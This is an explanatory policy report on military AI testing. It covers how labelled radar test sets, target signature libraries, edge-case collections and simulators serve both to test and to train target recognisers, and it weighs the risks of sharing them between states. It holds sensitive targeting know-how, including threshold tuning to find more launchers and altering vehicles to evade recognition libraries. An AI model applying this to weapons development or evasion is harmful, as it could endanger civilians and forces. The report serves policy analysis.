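# Military AI test data, target signature libraries and test simulators as training material

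## What are military AI test assets, and why would anyone share them?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in sensor data, steer aircraft and vehicles, and present options to commanders. Before they field such a system, they have to test it, using sensor recordings labelled with the right answers, catalogues of how known objects appear to a sensor, collections of difficult cases, simulators, and rules for scoring the results. Anything a military builds for this purpose is a test asset. Many test assets are as useful for building a system as for testing it, so a state that shares one to help another state's weapons make fewer mistakes may also help it build better weapons.

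Testing supports assurance, which is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. For a drone that looks for missile launchers, one claim might be that over open desert by day, it marks no more than one civilian lorry in a thousand as a launcher. Ten flights over a range in Nevada would be evidence. The argument has to explain why the results from Nevada would hold in another desert with different lorries. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and concluded that the argument is the weakest part of the case for AI agents, which choose their own tools and sources of information and change as they accumulate memory. The argument can also be weak for a simpler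 system that only recognises targets.

### Testing a drone's vehicle recogniser

Suppose the drone carries a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. Its vehicle recogniser is a form of automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. The developers show a model many examples instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. A training algorithm corrects the model's wrong answers by adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

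To make the examples, a crew parks tanks, launchers and lorries on a range, flies a radar past them at several heights and headings, and cuts the images into small pictures with one vehicle in each. Someone then labels each picture with the type of vehicle and, in a good set, the viewing angle, the radar band and the kind of ground. Data specialists correct wrong labels and remove corrupt records.

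The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how to split a set of pictures between training and testing. The office responsible for the guidebook has no approved policy on testing AI-enabled systems yet, and its *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* page refers testers to the guidebook in the meantime. Common practice is to set aside 10 to 30 percent of the pictures as a test set and keep them entirely out of training. Test teams may divide the test set further, into one set for the developers' own tests and one or more independent sets for outside testers. The developers train on the remaining pictures. They might divide these into five parts, train the recogniser on four, check it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the check. When performance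 stops improving, they train one last time on all five parts, and only then use the test set.

This separation guards against overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. A recogniser could memorise every training picture and still fail to recognise a lorry it had not seen before. A separate test set exposes that failure, provided it differs from the training set in the right ways. The Department of Defense wants the portions to be statistically similar, but warns that if they are too alike, the result is useless for conditions outside the training data.

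*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measures how badly a separate test set can mislead. A modern image network scored 99.1 percent on the standard test of MSTAR, a public American set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every picture, in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the ground. On a newer Chinese set of 40 civilian vehicle types, the same kind of network got 96.8 percent right on held-back pictures from the scenes it had trained on, but only 22.8 percent on new scenes. Testers who used only pictures from the familiar scenes would have missed this failure.

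So testers look for edge cases, the rare or difficult situations in which a system is likely to fail: snow, netting over a tank, a launcher parked against a barn. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding objects in imagery, correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures in 2024 and Military Times repeats them, though current versions may do better. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental targeting programme whose training data showed a single missile from one sensor angle. According to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the programme performed much worse after a subtle change in conditions. It was right about a quarter of the time but reported 90 percent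 confidence. The false confidence may be the worse defect, since an operator who sees a high number has no cue to check again.

No air force can fly its drone through every combination of weather, terrain, jamming and enemy deception. Testers therefore run thousands more cases in a simulator, software that imitates the drone, its sensors and its surroundings, and then fly a selection of them to check that the real drone behaves the same way. In the most realistic simulators, the drone's actual software runs in real time on imitation sensor inputs. Testers can then see whether the drone circles back for another look or goes on to attack after the software makes a mistake.

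The last step is to score the recogniser. Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers, and marks 60 as launchers. Of those 60, 40 are launchers and 20 are other vehicles, perhaps buses. The drone's accuracy, the share of all vehicles it got right, is 97 percent. A recogniser that never marked anything would be worthless but still reach 95 percent, so testers also use two other measures. Precision is the share of marked vehicles that are launchers, here 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of launchers that the drone found, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent.

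### Four kinds of asset and what they cost

Labelling sensor data, which means marking each picture with the correct answer, takes a lot of human work. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, gave the start-up Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). NGA describes the contract as its largest labelling effort to date and says it supports programmes including Maven. NGA officials cited by Breaking Defense believe it is the largest the US government has ever had. The labels are meant for training models, but labelling a test picture takes the same work.

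Collection is slow as well. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology made the dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types that Shaya later used. The work took nearly two years, even though anyone can buy these vehicles. A contractor flew a radar on a drone over five kinds of scene, mostly at night, and labelled the vehicles using photographs and records of where each one stood. The raw radar echoes fill about 25 terabytes. Liu and colleagues count 194,324 pictures, though Shaya points out that each one appears twice, in two coordinate systems.

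A target signature library is harder to make. A signature is the pattern an object leaves in a sensor, such as its radar return, heat pattern or radio emissions. A library collects the signatures of known objects, labelled by type and measurement conditions. Engineers may put a tank on a turntable and record its radar return degree by degree, or build an exact scale replica for a laboratory radar. For a foreign tank, somebody has to obtain one or observe it from a distance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, has examined how such material reaches weapon developers. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) classes radar signatures as "intelligence mission data", alongside geospatial mapping data.

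Gaps in a library reduce accuracy. With the amount of training data held constant, Shaya found that a network recognising vehicles from an unfamiliar height averaged 57 percent when the nearest angle in its training data was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Accuracy fell further for vehicle types left out of a partly filled library. At a 45-degree gap, it was 22.4 percent when no type had pictures at the test angle, but 9.0 percent on the few types without them when most others had them, because the network mostly mistook those few for the others. Filling the gaps is laborious. Forty types at four angles, in two radar bands and four polarisations (orientations of the radar wave), make 1,280 combinations in a single scene.

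Even a small edge-case set can be hard to produce, because its examples come from failed test flights and long searches through a simulator. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy fellow argues that outside vendors are unlikely to replicate fully the Pentagon's classified threat models and specialised edge cases. Ordinary data cannot replace them because it contains too few rare cases. If one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher, a representative sample of 10,000 pictures contains about one launcher. The Department of Defense cautions that for missions that depend on very rare events, a representative data set is insufficient and may even be counterproductive.

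Simulators can take years to build. The best-known delay was to the simulator for the F-35, a crewed fighter, which testers needed for complex scenarios that no live test could stage. GAO reported that in August 2020 the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft, and testers could not use it until engineers fixed it. By April 2022 full-rate production was more than ten years behind the original plan, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) attributes this largely to the simulator. The Pentagon kept buying up to 152 aircraft a year, and GAO warned that it might have to refit them if tests found faults. Simulators for learning systems are harder still to get right, because a model may react to simulated details that no human would notice, or depend on details that the simulator lacks.

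A simulator also needs a scoring rule to be useful as a test, such as points for finding a launcher and a heavy penalty for hitting a bus. The rule is easy to write down, but it reflects a good deal of military judgement about what matters. Agents that learn by trial and error can use the same rule as their reward. The Department of Defense observes that a better measure of such an agent, if one existed, would also make a better reward.

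Testing does not use up these assets. US test policy calls for reusable test scripts, tools and libraries, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). An asset may take years to build but costs almost nothing to copy, which makes sharing it both attractive and risky.

### When a test asset is a capability input

A capability input is something that lets its holder build a more effective military system, or build one sooner, than it otherwise could. Judging whether an asset qualifies means comparing what the recipient would field, and when, with and without it.

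Radar pictures of the rival's own tanks would barely pass that test, since the rival can take them itself. Pictures of the giver's tanks would pass easily, because the rival could otherwise get them only by espionage or in war. Pictures of civilian vehicles fall somewhere between. They might spare the recipient two years of flying and help its drone tell lorries from launchers, but once the set is public, another copy adds nothing. The answer depends as much on the recipient as on the asset, including what the recipient already holds, how fast it could make its own, and whether it has the engineers and drones to use it. An asset can also help a rival without being used in training. If the rival only checks its recogniser against a signature library and finds that it fails at steep angles, its engineers know what data to collect next.

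Sharing can also expose secrets and plans. Sharp pictures show how good the radar is, and a signature of a foreign launcher shows that somebody got close to one. A test set full of one country's air-defence vehicles, photographed against one kind of coast, suggests where its owner expects to fight. An asset can reveal such things and still be useless for training, while one that helps build a capability may contain no secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction among the risks of working with a rival, separating gains in dangerous capabilities worldwide, a relative gain for the rival, the exposure of sensitive information, and openings for deliberate harm such as hidden backdoors. From here on, this report focuses on capability and discusses secrets and plans only where they bear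 on it.

### The case for sharing, and the worry

An unreliable weapon in a rival's hands is dangerous to both sides. If a rival's drone mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher and attacks it during a crisis, the country that loses the lorry cannot tell whether the attack was a software error or an order, and it may shoot back. Better testing by the rival would make such errors rarer, which is a reason to help with it. An unofficial dialogue between Americans and Chinese has already discussed the testing of military AI. With partners, the motive can instead be to make their systems more capable, which is the purpose of Ukraine's data platforms.

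Rivals have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both governments wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

This precedent fits vehicle recognisers badly. A lock makes a warhead harder to set off without permission but doesn't change its yield, whereas a recogniser that mistakes fewer lorries for launchers is a better recogniser, and its owner decides how to use the improvement. Suppose a shared test asset helps the engineers of the drone that marked 60 vehicles, 40 of them launchers, to cut its wrong marks from 20 to 5 while it still finds 40 launchers. The owner could then lower the recogniser's threshold,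 the degree of certainty it needs before it marks a vehicle. The drone might again mark 20 wrong vehicles but find 47 of the 50 launchers. Buses would be in as much danger as before, and the country that shared the asset would find it harder to hide its launchers.

An owner may have its own reasons not to change the threshold, since missiles are expensive and killing civilians brings condemnation. But the giver cannot count on that or easily check the setting. Bucknall and colleagues reach a compatible ranking for AI safety work between rivals in general. They judge joint research on verification and on written protocols to be less difficult than joint infrastructure or joint evaluations. Test assets belong to the latter two areas, though the paper does not advise rivals to avoid either.

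## Why can a labelled test set also train a model?

Suppose testers have 2,000 radar pictures of vehicles, each with its correct label. They run the recogniser on every picture, compare its answers with the labels, and can sum up the result as an average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

In this formula, x_i is a picture, y_i is its label and n is the number of pictures. θ stands for the recogniser's weights, and f_θ(x_i) is its output for picture x_i, usually a probability for each type of vehicle. The loss function ℓ converts each output into a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct type. For a picture of a launcher, the penalty is about 0.1 if the recogniser assigns "launcher" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it assigns 0.1.

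A test keeps θ fixed and computes L. Training also computes L, then works out how L would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of those rates of change, one for each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats the step thousands of times, usually on a small batch of pictures each time. It needs pictures and labels, as the test does, so the same files serve both purposes. Course notes from Duke University call the average the "empirical risk" and compute it over the training set and other sets.

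Testers often report accuracy, precision or recall instead of the loss, but they calculate these from the same pictures and labels. Training uses the logarithmic loss because it changes with every change in the weights. It can't use accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually flips no answers and so doesn't show the algorithm which way to adjust them.

Only a convention separates testing a model on a labelled set from training on it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) writes that "Anything goes on the training set," while the test set is for ranking the finished models. Developers follow this convention because they want an accurate score. A foreign air force that receives a copy of the test set can train a model on it using its own computers, where the supplier cannot see. Scoring rules raise the same problem because a developer can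 use them as rewards in training.

### Five ways to use a test set

The strongest use of a labelled test set is to add it to the training data, which takes processors, engineers and a good number of pictures. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the number of pictures matters on 100 public datasets for object detection, the task of finding and naming objects in a picture. It scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall across object types on a scale from 0 to 100. A small detector called YOLOv8n scored 20.1 after training on ten examples of each object type, 38.7 after training on a random tenth of the training pictures, and 54.9 after training on all of them. The datasets average about 1,640 pictures, so the detector reached most of its full score with an average of fewer than 165 training pictures per dataset.

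A rival with no pictures of the giver's tanks could gain a lot from 2,000 of them, while one that already has a million pictures of the same vehicles in the same conditions would gain very little. Removing the labels before handing over the pictures reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Robicheaux and colleagues trained a detector on a tenth of their pictures, had it label the rest, kept its confident answers and trained again on everything. The score rose from 38.7 to 40.7.

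Fine-tuning needs fewer examples than training from scratch because it adjusts the weights of a model already trained on other data. GroundingDINO, a detector pre-trained on large collections of pictures, scored 15.7 on the 100 datasets before fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning on ten examples of each type. On the aerial datasets, its score rose from 21.8 to 31.8. The much smaller YOLOv8n scored 49.5 on aerial pictures when trained with all the labels, so ten examples per type were still too few to replace a full training set.

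A state with good models of its own would get more out of a few hundred leaked pictures than a state without them. Robicheaux and colleagues also ran a competition on 20 of their datasets, with the same ten examples per type. The winning team scored 50.1, against 33.3 for fine-tuned GroundingDINO. It had pre-trained its detector on five million web pictures, and it also trained on altered copies of the examples. Radar pictures are rare on the web, so pre-training teaches a model little about them. Results on medical scans may be a fair guide to radar. GroundingDINO scored 2.1 on the scans before fine-tuning and 17.9 after, a large improvement that still left a poor detector.

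A recipient can also use the test set to choose between models. Developers usually have several candidates, including versions of one model saved at different points in training. They compute the same average loss for each and keep the model with the lowest. The test pictures never change any weights, but the recipient fields a better model than it otherwise would. This method cannot produce a model better than the best candidate.

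Choosing the best of several trained models can take very few labels. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) tested a selection method on 26 tasks. In more than half of cases, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. The method uses the models' combined answers as a first guess at the correct labels, then has an expert label the examples most likely to distinguish the models. Someone who receives a finished test set can use only the examples in it, and earlier methods often needed several hundred to several thousand labels. If one recogniser is right 90 percent of the time and another 92 percent, 100 random pictures will not reliably tell them apart, because chance alone moves each score by about three points. With 2,000 pictures, chance moves each score by about 0.7 points.

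The recipient's own data may not be a substitute for the test set. Kay and colleagues point to research in which accuracy on one kind of data was unrelated, or even inversely related, to accuracy on another. A rival that chose its recogniser using pictures from its home ranges might pick the wrong one for the supplier's terrain, and a test set from that terrain would let it correct the choice.

Setting the recogniser's threshold is a smaller improvement. Engineers try different thresholds on the labelled pictures and keep the one with the best balance of precision and recall. Robicheaux and colleagues used a separate labelled set in this way to decide how confident their self-labelling detector had to be before they kept an answer. A threshold is a single number, so setting it doesn't take many pictures, but the set must include enough examples of the target. Each missed launcher lowers recall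 by two points if the set has 50 launchers, but by 20 points if it has five.

Rare errors take more pictures to measure. To be 95 percent confident that its drone wrongly marks no more than one civilian lorry in a thousand, the owner needs to test it on about 3,000 lorries without a single wrong mark. A set of a few hundred pictures can help the owner find more launchers, but it is too small to support that claim about lorries.

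The weakest use is to learn from the recogniser's failures what data to collect next. Researchers have turned this into a procedure called active learning. *Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) describes a loop in which developers train a detector, pick the unlabelled pictures likely to improve it most, pay people to label those and train again. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) adds a labelled set to the loop. Its method uses the detector's correct answers on that set to judge how far to trust it on each object type, then ranks unlabelled pictures by expected errors per unit of labelling work. Another state's test set could fill that role. The recipient would still have to fly the sensors and label the new pictures, so the benefit comes late. Even a dozen failures in snow would be a useful lead, though one failure might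 be chance.

### Training on the test part of a benchmark

Experiments on language models have directly measured how much a model gains from access to a test set. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026) used four sets of questions that already had separate training and test parts. MATH contains competition mathematics, GSM8K contains school word problems, HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams, and DeepScaler is a collection of mathematics problems that the researchers compiled. For each set, they trained one copy of a model on the training part and another on the test part. The models were the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models.

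The method was reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to a correct final answer. Chen and colleagues then gave both copies the test questions ten times and averaged the scores. The larger model answered these percentages of the test questions correctly:

| Question set | Before training | After training on the training part | After training on the test part |
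|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the test questions gave models almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues measured this advantage as the test-trained model's lead divided by its score, and it ranged from −0.77 to 1.07 percent across the four question sets and two model sizes. They conclude that the test questions resemble the training questions too closely to show whether a model can handle anything new.

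A leak of the test part would therefore give almost nothing to a developer that already has the training part, but it would give a developer that has neither part training material that may be about as good as the official kind. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the test-trained models answered only questions they had trained on.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for the value of a small leak. They trained models on a random tenth of the training part and scored them on the unseen test part. On HeadQA, the larger model rose from 52.2 to 72.9 percent, nearly as much as with the full set. On GSM8K it rose only from 88.4 to 88.8 percent. *Mirage or Method?* mentions claims that a single training example can match a whole dataset in this kind of training, and notes that nobody has established when such results hold.

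The models may also have seen the questions before the experiment began. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5 is susceptible to contamination, meaning that the web text it learned from already contained widely used benchmark questions. If the questions in this experiment were among them, both copies started with some knowledge of the test, which would shrink any gap between them. Chen and colleagues got similarly small gaps, at most 1.1 percent, with Llama-3-8B, a model from another family. That makes contamination of Qwen2.5 a less likely explanation, though Llama may have seen the questions too.

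Although the study's supervised comparison looks more relevant to target recognisers, which usually learn by supervised training (the process of lowering L described above), it shows little about what a competent effort would achieve. The gap was much larger, between 4.7 and 36 percent, but supervised training on the training part left all eight models worse than they had been before any training.

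The gap gives an estimate of how much a leaked military test set would help a developer that already has ordinary training data. It is small when the test repeats the training conditions and large when the test contains something new. A recipient can therefore learn more from a test set that exposes more faults. Shaya's vehicle network, which did well in familiar scenes and badly in new ones, would probably have improved a great deal if it had trained on pictures from the new scenes.

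What the recipient learns may not carry over to other conditions. Chen and colleagues trained models of two sizes on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, then tested them on five groups of problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to about two answers, but the gain shrank steadily from group to group in both models. Pictures of tanks on one coast might help a rival along that coast but do little for it elsewhere.

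### Why edge cases are worth more per example

One reason is that a few hard frames can account for most of the loss that training tries to reduce. If a recogniser gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 99 frames and 0.1 on one more, a launcher half buried in snow, the 99 easy frames add about 1.0 to the total loss and the snowy one adds 2.3, about 70 percent of the total. A mislabelled frame also produces a large loss, but it pushes the weights the wrong way. In a well-curated test set, someone has already separated the hard frames from the mislabelled ones.

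The other reason is that someone has already done the work of finding the hard cases. In an invented example, one frame in 100 from a drone's camera shows a hard condition, such as netting over a vehicle. To collect 2,000 such cases, a team has to screen 200,000 frames. At five seconds a frame, this takes about 280 hours, or seven working weeks for one person. A state that receives the 2,000 curated cases skips this work. If only one frame in 10,000 shows the condition, the state avoids screening 20 million frames.

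Software can do much of the first pass. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving records for rare and difficult situations. Automatic rules cut the total to 6,888 miles. People then reviewed those miles and kept about 30 percent, or about 0.03 percent of all the driving. The automatic rules worked because Waymo's software had already detected and tracked the objects in its recordings. A newcomer without such software would have to do far more by hand.

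Waymo's published collection also shows how little can separate test data from training data. The company divided 4,021 rare driving segments into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,505 for testing. It hides the last eight seconds of each test segment, which contain the answer. An outside developer who had those seconds would have nearly three-quarters more segments to train on.

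In experiments from 2025 and 2026, choosing training examples well mostly produced modest gains in object detection. *A model-agnostic active learning approach for animal detection from camera traps* (2025) selected varied pictures on which the detector's predictions were uncertain. Training on the selected 30 percent gave an mAP of 0.630 (on a scale of 0 to 1, with a lenient rule for locating the animal), compared with 0.611 for training on every picture. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) favoured rarer object types and, with a budget of only about 3,000 labels, beat the next best selection method by 2.8 points on one detector and 0.9 on another. On the second detector, some leading methods that pick whole pictures did no better than random choice for the same number of labelled boxes.

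A driving experiment found a larger effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, fine-tuned a driving model on 10,000 random driving clips and tested it on 53 rare events in a simulator. It scored 0.716 and had a collision rate of 11.1 percent. After they added clips of rare events to the training data, it scored 0.764 and had no collisions. The second model also trained on more data, and with so few events a handful of runs could account for the drop in collisions. Adding more rare clips from another company's cars did not raise the average score. It made the model worse at complex intersections, because the new clips contained too few intersections like those in the test. Edge cases collected by one army may be similarly unsuited to another army's drone.

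Hard examples can be the wrong ones to start with. Robicheaux and colleagues compared ways of choosing five training examples per object type from a set of street pictures. Random choice scored 16.6 and the best method scored 18.3. The best examples tended to be large, unobstructed views. A rival with no pictures of a launcher would probably learn more from a few clear pictures than from the same number showing it under netting. The netted pictures would become more useful once its recogniser could identify the vehicle.

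Chen and colleagues did find that harder mathematics problems made better training material. They sorted problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. On a test with equal numbers of problems from every level, the smaller models trained on the two hardest levels averaged 78.5 percent. Those trained on the two easiest averaged 72 percent, and the untrained model scored 69. With the larger model, training on the two hardest levels gave scores only two or three points higher than training on the easier ones.

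These results suggest that choosing examples well adds a few points to a detector's score, and sometimes nothing. It also reduces the work of finding and labelling examples, a benefit that is easier to measure and, for rare conditions, probably matters more.

### What the recipient loses by training on the test

Training a recogniser on a test set ruins the set as a test, because the recogniser can memorise all 2,000 pictures. An air force therefore has a reason not to train on a good test set, so sharing one might seem fairly safe.

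The recipient can avoid most of this loss. It can train on 1,600 of the pictures and keep 400 as a test, which would measure the accuracy of a recogniser that is right 90 percent of the time to within about 1.5 points. Or it can split the pictures into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four, as developers already do with training data. It may also have test ranges of its own. If the shared set has its only pictures of a certain condition, training on them would give it a better recogniser but a rougher measurement, and a military that mainly wants to hit more targets would probably accept that.

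Using a test set to choose or tune a model does less damage to the test than training on it. Choosing between five models on 2,000 pictures inflates the winner's score only slightly, although many rounds of tuning against the same pictures would inflate it more. Researchers routinely accept some inflation. In the experiment on difficulty, Chen and colleagues kept the saved version of each model that did best on the mixed-level test, then reported its score on that same test.

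A giver that shared the set to improve safety loses more if the rival trains on it. The rival's drone may now find more launchers, but the rival has weaker evidence of how often the drone mistakes a lorry for one. If the rival later reports a score of 98 percent on the shared pictures, the giver cannot tell whether the recogniser has improved or memorised the answers. A promise to use the set only for testing would not resolve this, because the giver cannot see what the rival did with its copy.

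## What is in a target signature library, and what followed when one was published?

The radar pictures in the last section would help a rival most if they showed vehicles it could not measure itself. A target signature library holds measurements of such vehicles. It needs a great many, because a vehicle looks different to a sensor from almost every angle.

### Why one vehicle has many signatures

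A radar sends out a pulse and records the echo. Engineers express how strongly an object reflects as its radar cross section, σ, an area in square metres. The power P_r that returns to the radar is

P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

Here P_t is the transmitted power, G measures how tightly the antenna focuses its beam, λ is the wavelength and R is the distance. At twice the distance, the echo is one-sixteenth as strong. A SAR makes up part of the loss by gathering echoes over a longer stretch of flight, which also lets it keep the same resolution at any distance. Its pictures still get noisier with distance, as *SAR Database Construction for Ground Targets at Multiple Angles* (Zhu, Geng and colleagues, 2022) points out.

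The viewing angle has a larger effect. A flat metal plate of area A that squarely faces the radar has a cross section of 4πA²/λ², where λ is the wavelength. For a plate one metre square and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, that is about 14,000 square metres. Turn the plate by 0.9 degrees and the echo almost vanishes, because the returns from its two halves cancel. A tank has dozens of plates, edges and corners, so in a SAR picture it appears as a cluster of bright points that brighten and dim as the radar flies around it.

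The crew can also change the signature by turning the turret, opening a hatch or bolting on fuel drums. The surroundings can change it too. A wall can block the radar's view. A tall tree can appear to lean over a vehicle parked in front of it, because a SAR places each echo by its distance from the radar and the top of the tree is closer to the aircraft than the trunk is.

In *NUDT4MSTAR*, an early version of their paper on the ATRNet-STAR set of 40 civilian vehicle types, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much these changes matter. They trained ten recognition methods under one set of conditions and tested them under another. Guessing among the 40 types would score 2.5 percent.

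| What differed between training and test pictures | Best score of the ten methods (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4 |
| Radar band | 89.2 |
| Polarisation | 84.6 |
| Angle at which the radar looks down (15 degrees in training; 30, 45 and 60 in the test) | 43.1 |
| Scene (open ground in training; city, factory and woodland in the test) | 33.6 |
| Vehicle's heading (one-sixth of the circle in training, the rest in the test) | 29.0 |

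The harder experiments also had fewer training pictures, but that explains little of the drop, because the polarisation and look-down experiments each trained on 24,361 pictures and their best scores were 41 points apart. So a library that covers a few angles in one kind of terrain is a poor basis for testing or training.

An infrared signature is a pattern of heat. The power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a tank's engine cover at 37 °C radiates about 14 percent more than equally emissive ground at 27 °C. After a night with the engine off, the tank may be as cool as the ground and almost disappear from the image. Sunlight warms one side of a vehicle, air absorbs some of the radiation before it reaches the camera, and a distant vehicle covers only a few pixels. An infrared library therefore needs images of the same vehicle hot and cold,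 by day and night, and in several seasons.

Radio signatures come from equipment that transmits, such as an air-defence radar. A library might record the frequency, the length of each pulse, the interval between pulses and the timing of the beam's sweeps. Distance weakens these signals but hardly changes their timing. The operator can change the timing at once by switching modes, and an army may reserve some modes for wartime, which would keep them out of libraries compiled in peacetime.

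### Measuring vehicles and simulating them

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) keeps an archive of sensor data for developers of target recognition. *A look into AFRL/SNA's sensor data archive and collection methodologies* (2005) describes the archive's two sources, measurement and simulation. Some measurements come from tightly controlled collections and others from exercises that resemble operations. A controlled collection can capture targets from every angle, with every picture correctly labeled, but an exercise is closer to what a drone would encounter in war.

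Controlled collection takes a lot of labour. In Liu and colleagues' project, eight people spent six months acquiring the data, and then 14 labellers and two inspectors worked for about four months. Even so, in four of the five scenes the team recorded each vehicle only at 30-degree intervals of heading.

Measuring a scale model on a turntable is cheaper than measuring a real tank and doesn't require access to one. *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR* describes how researchers measured models of the Soviet T-64 and T-72 tanks, each 1.7 metres long. A radar's resolution along its line of sight is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the frequency band it transmits. The researchers used 13 to 18 gigahertz, which gives a resolution of 3 centimetres. That is equivalent to about 12 centimetres on a seven-metre tank, finer than the 30 centimetres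 of the public American set.

Simulation starts from a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle's surfaces. Software calculates how a radar pulse would bounce off them at each angle and frequency, then turns the calculated echoes into a picture in the same way as real ones. An exact calculation for a whole vehicle takes too much computing, so the software uses approximations. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* lists other simplifications. The simulated ground is flat and has no rocks or plants, and the vehicle has no dents or dirt.

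Developers used signature libraries for recognition before neural networks took over. A template recogniser compares a new picture x with each stored picture t, pixel by pixel:

d(x, t) = (1/N) Σ (x_k − t_k)²

Here N is the number of pixels, and the recogniser chooses the vehicle type with the smallest d. With one template for every five degrees of heading, each type needs 72 templates for each height. Novak, Owirka and colleagues describe a two-stage template classifier at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*. It sharpens the radar image before matching it. A library needs little conversion before it can be used to build a recogniser like this, because the stored signatures already make up most of the information the recogniser relies on.

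### Whose vehicles the library shows

If the United States gave China signatures of the M1 tank, China could put them in a missile's seeker, the sensor and software that guide it to a target, and the missile would get better at finding M1s. The United States might still have a safety reason to share them, since China could also program its drones not to attack M1s during a crisis. But the same signatures would help the drones target the tanks if their orders changed. Allies have more reason to share signatures, because each wants the other's weapons to recognise its tanks and not fire on them.

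Signatures of China's own tanks would show Chinese engineers which angles and variants American aircraft had recorded. The engineers could then move the fuel drums or hang netting until the tanks no longer matched the library. The main effect would be to weaken American recognisers, because the signatures would do little to improve China's own.

A library of a third country's vehicles would help China target that country's forces. Two rivals might find it easy to agree on such an exchange because it exposes neither of them, but the third country would bear the risk without having a say.

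These categories overlap because many armies use the same equipment. Russia, Ukraine and India all operate the T-72, so a T-72 library shows a Russian recipient both its own tanks and Ukraine's. It would also give China a way to recognise Indian T-72s. Tanks can also change hands through export or capture, and nobody can recall a library afterwards.

### The public release of MSTAR

The best-documented release of a signature library is MSTAR, the set of radar pictures on which Shaya's network learned to recognise the ground. It is named after the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme, run by AFRL and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes the public part. The public pictures come from flights near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base,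 Florida, in November 1996. The radar had a resolution of one foot and was pointed 15, 17, 30 or 45 degrees below the horizontal.

The release filled seven CDs and included 17,096 pictures of targets, of which 14,557 show ten vehicles and 2,539 show a geometric test object. Eight of the vehicles are Soviet-designed fighting vehicles, among them the T-72 and T-62 tanks and the BMP-2 infantry carrier, and the other two are a truck and a bulldozer. The T-72 has the widest coverage, with 11 individual tanks that differ in fuel drums, armour and version. Each file also records the vehicle, its position and the radar's settings.

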